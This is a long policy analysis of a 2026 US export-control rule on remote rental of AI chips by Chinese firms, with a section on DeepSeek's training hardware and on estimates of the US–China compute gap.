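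BIS cannot inspect most of the world's data centres, so it makes sense to use suppliers' control over new chips to get information about their customers. The rule works best against companies that would rather not ask who their customers are. It does less about dishonest customers, who can fill in the forms convincingly. The same problem arises with Super Micro's alleged front company.

Katten advises data-centre operators to ban Chinese use and resale in their contracts, and to reserve the right to audit, suspend or cut off a customer. It also suggests that lenders treat a breach of the export rules as grounds for calling in a loan. If lenders do this, a small cloud company that takes on a large Chinese customer without a licence would risk losing its financing as well as its chip supply.

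### What fits below the threshold

The threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy each year without a licence, and WilmerHale calls it "notably low". It still leaves room for serious work. To estimate how much, divide 12 million by 16 to get the speed on 16-bit numbers in trillions of operations a second, then multiply by utilisation (the share of peak speed that a training run achieves) and by time:

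1. 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second.
2. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is 300,000 trillion, or 3 × 10^17.
3. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds.
4. The total is about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

This is roughly 70 per cent of the computation that DeepSeek used to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. The same chips would reach V3's total in a little over four months. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek largely did, could go up to twice as fast. At the 16-bit speed, the chips would take more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule classed a model as advanced.

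The rentals described in the press were all well above the threshold:

| Reported rental | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese engineers in Kuala Lumpur, 2025 | About 2,400, assumed to be H100s | 38 million | 3 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta, 2025 | About 2,300 Blackwell chips, assumed to be B200s | 83 million | 7 |
| ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, 2026 | 36,000 B200s | 1,296 million | 108 |

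A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected providers. Ten providers could give it the equivalent of 7,570 H100s without any of them needing a licence under this provision. For inference, chips spread across providers are nearly as good as one large cluster, because each user's request can go to any site. The same is true for generating synthetic data, running small experiments, and producing the many attempts at a problem that reinforcement learning requires.

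Pre-training a single model this way is much harder, because connections between distant sites are slow. Joining the sites might also make them "linked" under the rule. But each provider would see only its own part of the work and would not be liable without knowledge of the rest. BIS has no register of renters that would let it add up one customer's rentals across providers.

The rule is a much greater obstacle to ByteDance than to a small laboratory. ByteDance would need at least 109 providers to replace its planned Malaysian cluster, while a start-up could train a model of V3's size with one provider if it accepted a slower training run. Better algorithms will also let developers do more with 12 million TPP each year. BIS could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover more ordinary customers, such as Chinese manufacturers that run software in Europe.

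### Chips already installed abroad

BIS treats a later change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission, because a rule covering only new shipments would have let Chinese companies keep the chips they were already renting. If a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba, the data centre must first get a licence. According to Katten, this applies even if the current owner took no part in the original purchase. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient in writing about this condition.

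A foreign-made product with only a small share of controlled American content normally falls outside the EAR. BIS also limited this exemption, and according to National Law Review, companies that know of a prohibited use cannot rely on it for servers containing the chips. A Taiwanese server maker that knows of such a use is therefore subject to the rule even if most of the server's content is Taiwanese.

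Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious because a cloud company that cannot buy new chips will fall behind its competitors within a few years. It would matter less to a company that planned to close anyway or had already bought all the chips it wanted.

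The deadline may be hard to meet. Nvidia says the government took more than six months to review its H200 sales, and an operator whose application took that long would still be waiting in May. The operator would then have to either suspend a customer or hope that BIS would tolerate the delay.

Ninety days is also long enough for a large training run. If all 36,000 of ByteDance's planned B200s were running when the rule took effect, they could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations by the deadline at 40 per cent utilisation, around 75 times what V3 needed. Nobody has confirmed how many of the chips were installed. BIS was probably trying to avoid a sudden cut-off that could bankrupt operators in friendly countries, but the delay gives customers with large clusters a strong incentive to use them heavily before February.

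BIS can act against particular data centres sooner. It gave itself the power to tell a company, by letter if it wishes, that certain sales need a licence. The government used such a letter to stop sales of the H20 in April 2025. BIS could have restricted shipments to Megaspeed by writing to its remaining suppliers, without waiting for the Entity List.

### The exception for recommender systems

The data-centre control has one exception. No licence is needed if a Chinese customer uses the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, services or content. Online shops use such systems, and TikTok uses one to choose the next video. A system that generates new text, images, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must report who the customer is, the amount of computing power and the checks it has made.

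The exception protects a large and mostly harmless business. A company that sells clothes in Europe, for example, needs to recommend clothes to customers there. It is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse, because recommender systems can run on the same chips that train language models, and ByteDance does both kinds of work. A provider that rents ByteDance 5,000 H100s to rank videos cannot easily tell whether ByteDance also uses some of them to train a chatbot. The provider could look for clues in network traffic and power use, but a customer could mix the two kinds of work to hide a training run.

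BIS has also described the exception inconsistently. Katten found that the preamble, where BIS explains the rule, gives data centres running recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, while the regulation itself exempts them with no time limit. Courts normally give a regulation's text priority over its preamble, but a cautious operator may apply for a licence anyway.

### New licence requirements by country

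The second part of the rule applies to chips based on their destination, regardless of who will use them. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS believes these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". BIS will judge applications case by case, considering how good each country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. It can extend the requirement to more countries.

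Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must report each month's transactions by the first business day of the following month. The reports must include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any additional end users, and the type and number of chips.

This gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage. Microsoft can fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian university generally needs one for a single server. The Diffusion Rule would have let the university buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. But the new rule sets no cap on chips per country, so Malaysia could get far more than the 50,000 H100s the Diffusion Rule would have allowed by default.

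The exemption also depends on the American company being genuine. As in Operation Gatekeeper, buyers could make false claims about American customers. A smuggler could set up a Delaware company and have it order servers for Kuala Lumpur. The monthly reports would give BIS a name and a quantity to check, but its 11 export control officers abroad may not have time to check them.

American companies are exempt from the country requirement, but WilmerHale points out that the data-centre control has no exception for them. A supplier could therefore ship any number of chips to Oracle in Malaysia without a licence, unless it knew that Oracle would rent more than 12 million TPP of them to ByteDance.

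The United Arab Emirates has its own provision. Holland & Knight reports that chips going there need a licence unless only certain pre-approved organisations are involved in the transaction. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) shows that the Emirates were on the longer licence list BIS introduced in 2023. BIS changed its country groups in the Emirates' favour in July 2026. The provision probably keeps some control over sales there while leaving room for the large projects the US and Emirati governments have agreed on.

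### Was renting to Chinese companies already illegal?

BIS claims that many of the largest rentals already needed a licence under its 2023 requirement for chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China. BIS says in the preamble to the new rule that this requirement has always covered cases where such a company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, which BIS defines as using more than 50 per cent of the centre's computing power.

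The two tests catch different data centres:

| Data centre | Chinese use | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 60 H100s by one Chinese company | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 2,000 H100s by one Chinese company | Yes | No |
| 36,000 B200s | All by ByteDance | Yes | Yes |

As BIS reads the rules, anyone who supplied chips for a cluster dedicated to ByteDance already needed a licence before November 2026. The small data centre in the first row needs one too, even though its 60 H100s are far below the new threshold. This limits the use of many small providers, because a company that rents from ten of them must also stay below half of each one's capacity.

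The 50 per cent figure is hard to find in earlier writing by BIS and others. According to Mondaq's 2023 summary, the worldwide chip controls were meant to stop companies from getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. Less than six months before the new rule, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) described the requirement as covering exports "to entities headquartered in" the listed countries. A company that read this had little reason to calculate each tenant's share of a data centre.

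BIS nevertheless tells companies to submit a voluntary self-disclosure if they broke the requirement. The decision is difficult for a supplier that equipped a Malaysian data centre in 2024 believing that renting was lawful. Reporting the sale could reduce a fine but would amount to accepting BIS's reading. If the supplier stays silent and BIS later finds the sale, the fine could be up to twice the value of the transaction. Katten recommends consulting a lawyer before disclosing anything, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

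If BIS tried to punish a supplier for such a sale, the supplier would have a good argument that it had no fair warning. BIS may care more about leverage than fines, since companies that fear an investigation of their old contracts have a reason to cooperate on new ones.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity is none of these. The new rule must be consistent with the Act, and some of the rule's provisions are more legally secure than others.

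BIS has strong grounds for restricting new shipments, because it has long made licences depend on how the buyer will use the goods, as with spare parts for Chinese supercomputers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", which is a fair description of the restriction on new shipments.

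The provision on changes of use is less certain. The EAR already define a transfer within a foreign country to include a change in an item's end use, which supports BIS. But an operator could argue that a data centre uses its chips to rent out computing power, and that a new customer does not change that use. If BIS can treat every new customer as a transfer, it is in effect regulating the rental service itself.

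The 90-day deadline has the weakest legal basis. A data centre that has rented the same chips to the same Chinese customer since 2024 has neither exported anything nor changed how it uses the chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the operator would break by continuing. It also notes that BIS does not define the "significant" computing power that triggers the deadline, though BIS seems to mean 12 million TPP. The threatened penalty, refusing future exports to the operator, avoids part of this problem because BIS clearly has the power to impose it.

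A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would settle the question by extending the 2018 law to cover access to controlled technology, including AI chips, through cloud services. It has bipartisan support but has not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed the extra authority. Opponents of the rule can now ask why BIS wanted Congress to grant a power it claims to have already. This is awkward for BIS but does not prove that it lacks the power, since agencies often ask for a clear law to avoid a lawsuit they expect to win.

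In January 2025, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* addressed the same problem by warning cloud providers that they could be liable for aiding an unlawful export of model weights if they helped train the most advanced models for companies based outside the United States and its close allies. Weights cross a border when the customer takes them home, so BIS did not have to claim that renting a chip was an export. The November 2026 rule repealed the control on weights, which also ended this way of regulating rentals.

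A court may not settle the question soon. The 2018 Act lets BIS issue rules without the usual public consultation and exempts those rules from most of the ordinary grounds for legal challenge. A foreign operator might have to wait until BIS tried to penalise it and then argue that the agency had exceeded its powers, and few cloud companies will risk their supply of Nvidia chips to do that.

### Data centres in the United States

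The rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. National Law Review concludes that it does not cover renting from an American data centre. ByteDance would not need a licence under this rule to rent 10,000 H100s in Texas, but its provider would need one to install the same chips for it in Malaysia.

There is a case for treating the two differently. A data centre in Texas is subject to American courts and search warrants, and the government can order it to cut off a customer without asking another country for help. The rent also goes to an American business. But the customer can still take a finished model home, just as it can from a data centre in South-East Asia. BIS's 2025 warning about models for weapons or military intelligence applies to American providers too.

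The government also has limited information about who rents chips located in the United States. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks are based on a separate order, which Trump signed at the end of his first term.

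Such a rule would require disclosure but would not by itself stop anyone from renting chips. It would still fill a large gap, because a German data centre must now tell its chip supplier about its Chinese customers, while one in Virginia does not have to. If Chinese companies move their training to the United States to avoid the new licence requirement, the government will want to know how much computing power they use. Congress could go further by writing the Remote Access Security Act to cover American data centres too.

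### How companies and governments are responding

Law firms have been the first to respond in detail, on behalf of clients who will have to carry out the checks. Holland & Knight expects a "significant new compliance burden" throughout the supply chain. Morrison Foerster encourages companies to object through trade associations as well as in formal comments. Companies with no Chinese customers have less to worry about, and Katten points out that a data centre in Europe can keep buying American chips for ordinary customers.

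The governments of the five newly listed countries have a harder decision. They want the investment that data centres bring, and until November they had no strong reason to ask who was renting the chips. The Commerce Department now says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and The Vanguard USA reports that the department's response could include restricting those countries' exports to the United States. Malaysia sells the United States large amounts of electronics, so such restrictions could cost it more than losing some data centres.

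Malaysia had begun to tighten its own rules shortly before BIS acted. Its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose how many graphics processors they import and how much power they use. Regulators could then compare the two figures. A thousand eight-chip servers should draw about 10 megawatts when busy, so if a company has imported that many and its site uses only 2 megawatts, some of the servers are idle or missing. Such a comparison could have raised questions about the alleged front company in the Super Micro case, whose servers would have needed over 100 megawatts. But power use does not show who is renting the chips. To enforce the American threshold, Malaysia would also have to collect the names of large customers, some of which are Chinese companies it has encouraged to invest.

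Beijing can reduce the effect of the rule on its own by letting in more H200s. If about 600,000 of them are waiting in Hong Kong, as Reuters' sources said, they could replace more than seven clusters the size of the one ByteDance planned in Malaysia. Keeping them out made some sense while Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad, because it protected Huawei's sales at home. If BIS now refuses most licences for rentals, Beijing will have to either admit more H200s or ask its developers to manage with less computing power until Huawei can supply them.

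## DeepSeek and the size of the US lead

The controls preserve the US lead only if a shortage of chips holds back Chinese models. Both sides of the debate about this cite DeepSeek. The company grew out of a hedge fund run by its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. It publishes its models' weights and detailed accounts of how it trains them, so outsiders can check more of its claims than they can for the leading American developers.

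### What it took to train V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, the version of the H100 with slower links. DeepSeek measured the work in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and assumed a rental price of $2 for each:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
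| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The total became famous, but it covers only the final training run. It leaves out earlier experiments, failed attempts, data, salaries and the purchase of the chips. The chips alone would have cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a final run may use a fifth or less of the computing in a development programme. On that basis, developing V3 would have required at least $28 million of computing at DeepSeek's assumed price.

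V3 still took little computing power to train. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did no better on tests but took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3. Most of the difference comes from a design called mixture of experts, in which the model sends each token to a few of its specialised parts. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion, which is also 11 times as many, and the two companies trained on similar amounts of text.

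DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours. This is believable because the standard formulas for estimating computing time from a model's size and training data predict about 2.5 million, according to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). DeepSeek found a more efficient design, but it still needed a lot of computing power.

V3 is weak evidence about the present controls, because DeepSeek used the H800, a chip that BIS had left uncontrolled for a year. It is better evidence of how few chips a good model can need. ChinaTalk estimates that Nvidia sold China about 116,000 H800s, and DeepSeek used less than 2 per cent of that number.

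### The chips behind V4

Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to move to Huawei's chips, but the company failed to train its next model on them and had to delay the release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* alleged that the company had turned to several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to six unnamed people cited in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, dealers had servers containing the chips installed legally in South-East Asia, then took them apart and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this.

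In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that the Blackwell chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew (The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*).

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash. Accounts of the hardware conflict:

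- Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Huawei's chips.
- Huawei claimed only that its chips did part of the training of Flash, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*.
- Two people in the chip industry said DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia for training, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms push beyond Nvidia as DeepSeek turns to Huawei*.

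Separating the stages of training resolves much of the conflict. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham calculates that these could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on them.

Will DePue's analysis of published weights is the best technical evidence that it used Nvidia's. He published it on 12 November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. The method works as follows:

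1. Before training, a developer fills the model with pseudo-random numbers, which a program generates from a starting number called a seed.
2. The chip divides this job among its processing units, so the same seed puts the numbers in different places on different chips. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the counts: Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 units, while Blackwells have 148 or 152.
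3. Training changes most of the numbers but hardly touches a few, such as those for words that never appear in the training data.
4. The investigator tries many seeds and chip layouts until one reproduces the surviving numbers.

DePue tested 469 rows of V4-Flash's weights on a B300, a Blackwell chip, and reproduced 445 of them exactly, according to the Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 reproduced none. For the older V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed. The method also gave the correct hardware for 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

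Chance cannot explain 445 exact matches, so DeepSeek almost certainly created V4-Flash's starting weights on a Blackwell chip. It could then have moved the model to other chips, though a company would normally start a training run on the chips it plans to use throughout. The weights don't show where the chips were or who owned them, so DeepSeek could have rented them abroad.

DePue's results have still had little outside checking. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed them, but he does not name the researchers. Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* says that by mid-November nobody outside had fully repeated the tests on real chips, and that his public files left out V4-Pro.

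DePue estimates that training V4-Pro took about 3,000 Blackwells, if DeepSeek used that kind of chip. At 2.3 H100s per chip, that is about 6,900 H100-equivalents, or 1.4 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of what smugglers brought into China in 2025. Enforcement would have to be nearly perfect to deny one determined company that many chips. It is more likely to limit the number of such companies and how many experiments each can run.

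A Chinese company can also train a large model without Nvidia chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the claim plausible and estimates that the final training run took about 33 days. LongCat performs well below the leading models, however. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300, another Blackwell chip, can do as much training work as eight to ten Huawei chips, but only as much inference as three to five. The controls therefore hurt Chinese developers most in training, where they need the most chips working together.

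### Two readings of DeepSeek

People who think the controls failed argue that a shortage of chips made DeepSeek efficient, and that this efficiency made up for the missing chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a version of this argument and adds that export controls on chips have not preserved lasting advantages. DeepSeek's V3 model partly supports this argument, because it came close to the best American models at a small fraction of the cost.

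The weakness of this argument is that American companies can use the same methods, which DeepSeek publishes. A new design that gets twice as much from each chip does so whether a company has 10,000 chips or 200,000. Efficiency makes up for a chip shortage only if Chinese developers keep finding methods that Americans are slow to copy, or if extra computing power stops improving models much.

People who think the controls worked quote DeepSeek. Liang said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". When DeepSeek released V4, it charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Baptista. It expected the price of Pro to fall sharply once Huawei delivered more machines. The pricing is more convincing evidence than a general complaint, because a company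 that wants users is unlikely to ration its best model by price if it has a choice.

Liang was blunter in a meeting with investors in 2026, if the leaked minutes are genuine. Zhang reports in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* that Liang attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the minutes. But Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended a further fundraising round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, which suggests that those reports were not entirely invented.

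Liang was raising money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to blame a lack of them. Export controls are also not the only cause cited in the minutes. Liang said that the largest American models use about 800 billion weights per token, roughly ten times as many as China's best, though his figure for the American models is a guess because their developers don't publish it. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that large even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing. By 2026, then, the company was short of money as well as chips.

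The Low Down published a translated transcript, also unconfirmed, in which Liang named high-quality labelled data as a third limit. He said American companies were ahead in it because they had started earlier, with more money and more chips, and that neither money nor chips now determined how fast Chinese companies could catch up.

Meituan said its chips had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes, and that this became the main bottleneck in training LongCat. Its complaint is more specific than Liang's and concerns memory, one of the things BIS controls directly.

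### How much computing power China has

The totals matter more than one company's stock. ChinaTalk published a count by route in April 2026, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a figure for the American side. Epoch AI estimated in October that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States. All the figures below are in H100-equivalents:

| Route | Median | Range | Source and date |
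|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
| Smuggled, alternative estimate | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI, to the end of 2025 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
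| China, all routes | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | ChinaTalk, April 2026 |
| In the United States | About 14 million | | 72 per cent of a world total of 20 million |

Most of the legal purchases needed no licence, because they were A100s bought before the controls or chips that Nvidia designed to stay below the thresholds. The H200s that arrived later in 2026 would add only about 3 per cent to China's total.

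On these figures, the United States hosts about eight times as much AI computing power as China. The ratio is smaller if we count the computing power each country's companies can use, because Chinese developers rent some of theirs from American companies.

What each source counts also explains why published estimates of China's share differ so much. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Its October figure for chips that ended up in China, including those made there, is about 10 per cent. ChinaTalk's total is 14 per cent because it includes rented chips. These shares are consistent with one another, partly because ChinaTalk takes many of its inputs from Epoch AI.

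Rented computing power is the largest item in the table and the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and the top of that range would nearly quadruple China's total. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with them from China. This is hard to reconcile with reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in South-East Asia. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so their distance from China hardly matters.

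A second ChinaTalk author estimated the total from demand. He worked out how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also got about 2.8 million. He had not seen the first result, but he admits to a lot of guessing. Catalogues of individual sites can't replace such estimates. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), one such database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI computing performance.

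The table probably overstates the performance of Chinese-made chips because it counts their peak arithmetic speed. By that measure, one GB300 equals about five of Huawei's best chips, but in training it does the work of eight to ten. For training large models, the 904,000 H100-equivalents made in China may therefore amount to little more than half that number.

China's share will probably fall unless it can import more. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and Huawei cannot keep up. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and about 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. In that case, Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory in 2028 and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would produce about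 a hundred times as much computing power overall. The Institute for Progress, cited by the Hudson Institute, puts Huawei's output in 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent of America's.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That would be about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

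### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap in models looks much smaller than the gap in chips. Researchers usually express it as a lag, meaning how long ago the leading models could do what the followers can do now. Three figures from 2026 measure different things:

| Who gives the figure | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models with published weights and closed models | About 4 months |
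| UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models | Two Chinese models and the frontier, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Minutes of DeepSeek's investor meeting | DeepSeek and the leading American companies, in its own judgement | 12 to 18 months |

Epoch AI's figure compares countries only loosely, since some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed. The Institute's figure covers Chinese models, but only in one field. DeepSeek's own estimate is the broadest and the least rigorous. It could take into account weaknesses that tests miss, or models that American companies have built but not released. It is also the only one of the three that comes from people who build such models, and they had little reason to make their company look worse to investors.

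If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, China's eightfold gap in chips equals a little over two years of growth, yet its models lag American ones by only four to 18 months. Efficient design could account for part of the difference. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers, and Chinese developers may be learning from American models.

### Why the effect of the controls is hard to isolate

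The licensing records give a rough idea of what China would have bought with fewer restrictions. By May 2026 companies had asked BIS for permission to sell China 3.4 million chips about as powerful as the H200. If all of them had arrived, China's estimated stock would have risen from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to over 6 million. Some applicants probably asked for more than they needed, expecting BIS to cut their orders. Beijing would also have blocked many of the chips, as it did with those BIS approved. But the requests are strong evidence that Chinese companies wanted far more computing power than they had.

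The effect of chip controls on Chinese models is harder to test because developers kept using older chips for years. China legally bought about 217,000 H100-equivalents before October 2023. In November 2026, the newest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Those companies may also have smuggled or rented some of their Hoppers. Either way, a rule from 2023 might not have its full effect until American developers have trained several generations of models on much larger Blackwell clusters.

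Copying also hides the effect of the chip controls. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which can take far less computing than learning to produce such answers independently. The official who spoke to Reuters in February alleged that DeepSeek had probably done this with models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations, and The Decoder reports that Google had complained too. If they are right, the short lag does not show that chips are unimportant, because DeepSeek benefited indirectly from the American companies' chips. But it also means that a developer can narrow an American lead by using an ordinary chatbot account, which no chip control covers. A developer that depends on copying should still find it hard to get ahead of the models it copies.

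There would have been a gap even without export controls. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so they have less to spend on chips. China's computing power is also spread over many developers. Liang complained that far too many Chinese companies were building basic models, compared with perhaps three in the United States. Combining their chips would help the best of them even if China had no more chips in total.

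Formal studies have not solved the problem. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) uses an event study, which compares activity before and after a policy. The researchers counted how often programmers copied projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, around four dates: the 2022 law subsidising American chipmaking and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. They compared projects related to language models with other projects, using the week before each date as the baseline. They inferred programmers' regions from the time of day.

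This design can detect a change in interest in open AI software but not in the quality of Chinese models. The timing of the controls is also a problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released V3 about three weeks after those of December 2024. Either release could have caused a surge in copying unrelated to export controls, and that surge would have affected language-model projects much more than the comparison group.

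*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that controls had hindered innovation. Affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. These findings fit the argument that controls push China to build its own industry, but spending and patents measure effort more than output. Chinese chipmakers could become more inventive while AI developers still did not have enough chips.

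*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) presents a theoretical model of whether a developer prevents harm by keeping its weights private when rivals may soon publish similar ones. Chip controls could help by slowing the training of rival models, but they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Applying the theoretical model requires an estimate of how much the controls slow rivals down, and nobody has a reliable one.

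The controls have very probably kept a large amount of computing power out of China. They have probably also made Chinese models weaker or delayed them, but nobody can say by how many months.

### What a lead is for

How long a lead the United States needs depends on what it wants to do with it. The most common goal is military advantage, and supporters of tight controls fear that China would divert commercial chips to its armed forces. A few months' lead in models may matter little for this purpose, because armed forces usually take years to adopt new technology, and anyone can download the open models China already has. The eightfold gap in chips could matter more, because an army or intelligence agency that runs AI on a large scale needs computing power every day.

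A lead could also give developers time to make their models safe. A company a year ahead could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still release it first, which a company four months ahead could not do. But this works only if American companies use the time, and a lead alone doesn't make them do so. They compete with one another as well as with China, and a company that delays a release for safety can lose customers to an American rival within weeks. A national lead does make it easier for the government to slow all of them at once, because it weakens the objection that China would overtake them.

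The third use is bargaining. Washington could offer chips in return for something it wants from Beijing, such as limits on dangerous AI. It has already traded away parts of the controls, but for ordinary commercial reasons, as when BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after trade talks. Trading chips for concessions would also mean giving up some of the US lead, and Beijing has less reason to accept if it thinks it can manage without American chips. The Business Times argued that the release of V4 gave China new confidence shortly before a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, because DeepSeek had adapted the model to Huawei's chips.

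Critics argue that the controls intensify the AI race they are meant to help the United States win. When Reuters asked about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. A government that believes its rival wants to hold it back permanently has good reason to spend more on AI and to distrust any proposal to slow down. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, said the controls were also "forcing China to build an alternative stack" of chips and software. If China completes that stack, the United States will have less to offer in a negotiation, and an agreement that relied on tracking chips would need Beijing's help to count those made by Huawei.

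This objection is strongest against controls that look permanent and cover everything. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so lifting the controls would not end the competition. A China with several times as many chips might also see less need for an agreement. It might be more willing to negotiate while it is short of computing power, provided it believes an agreement would bring some relief. Washington has repeatedly changed the controls for reasons of trade and domestic politics, and has never published what China would have to do about AI to have them eased.
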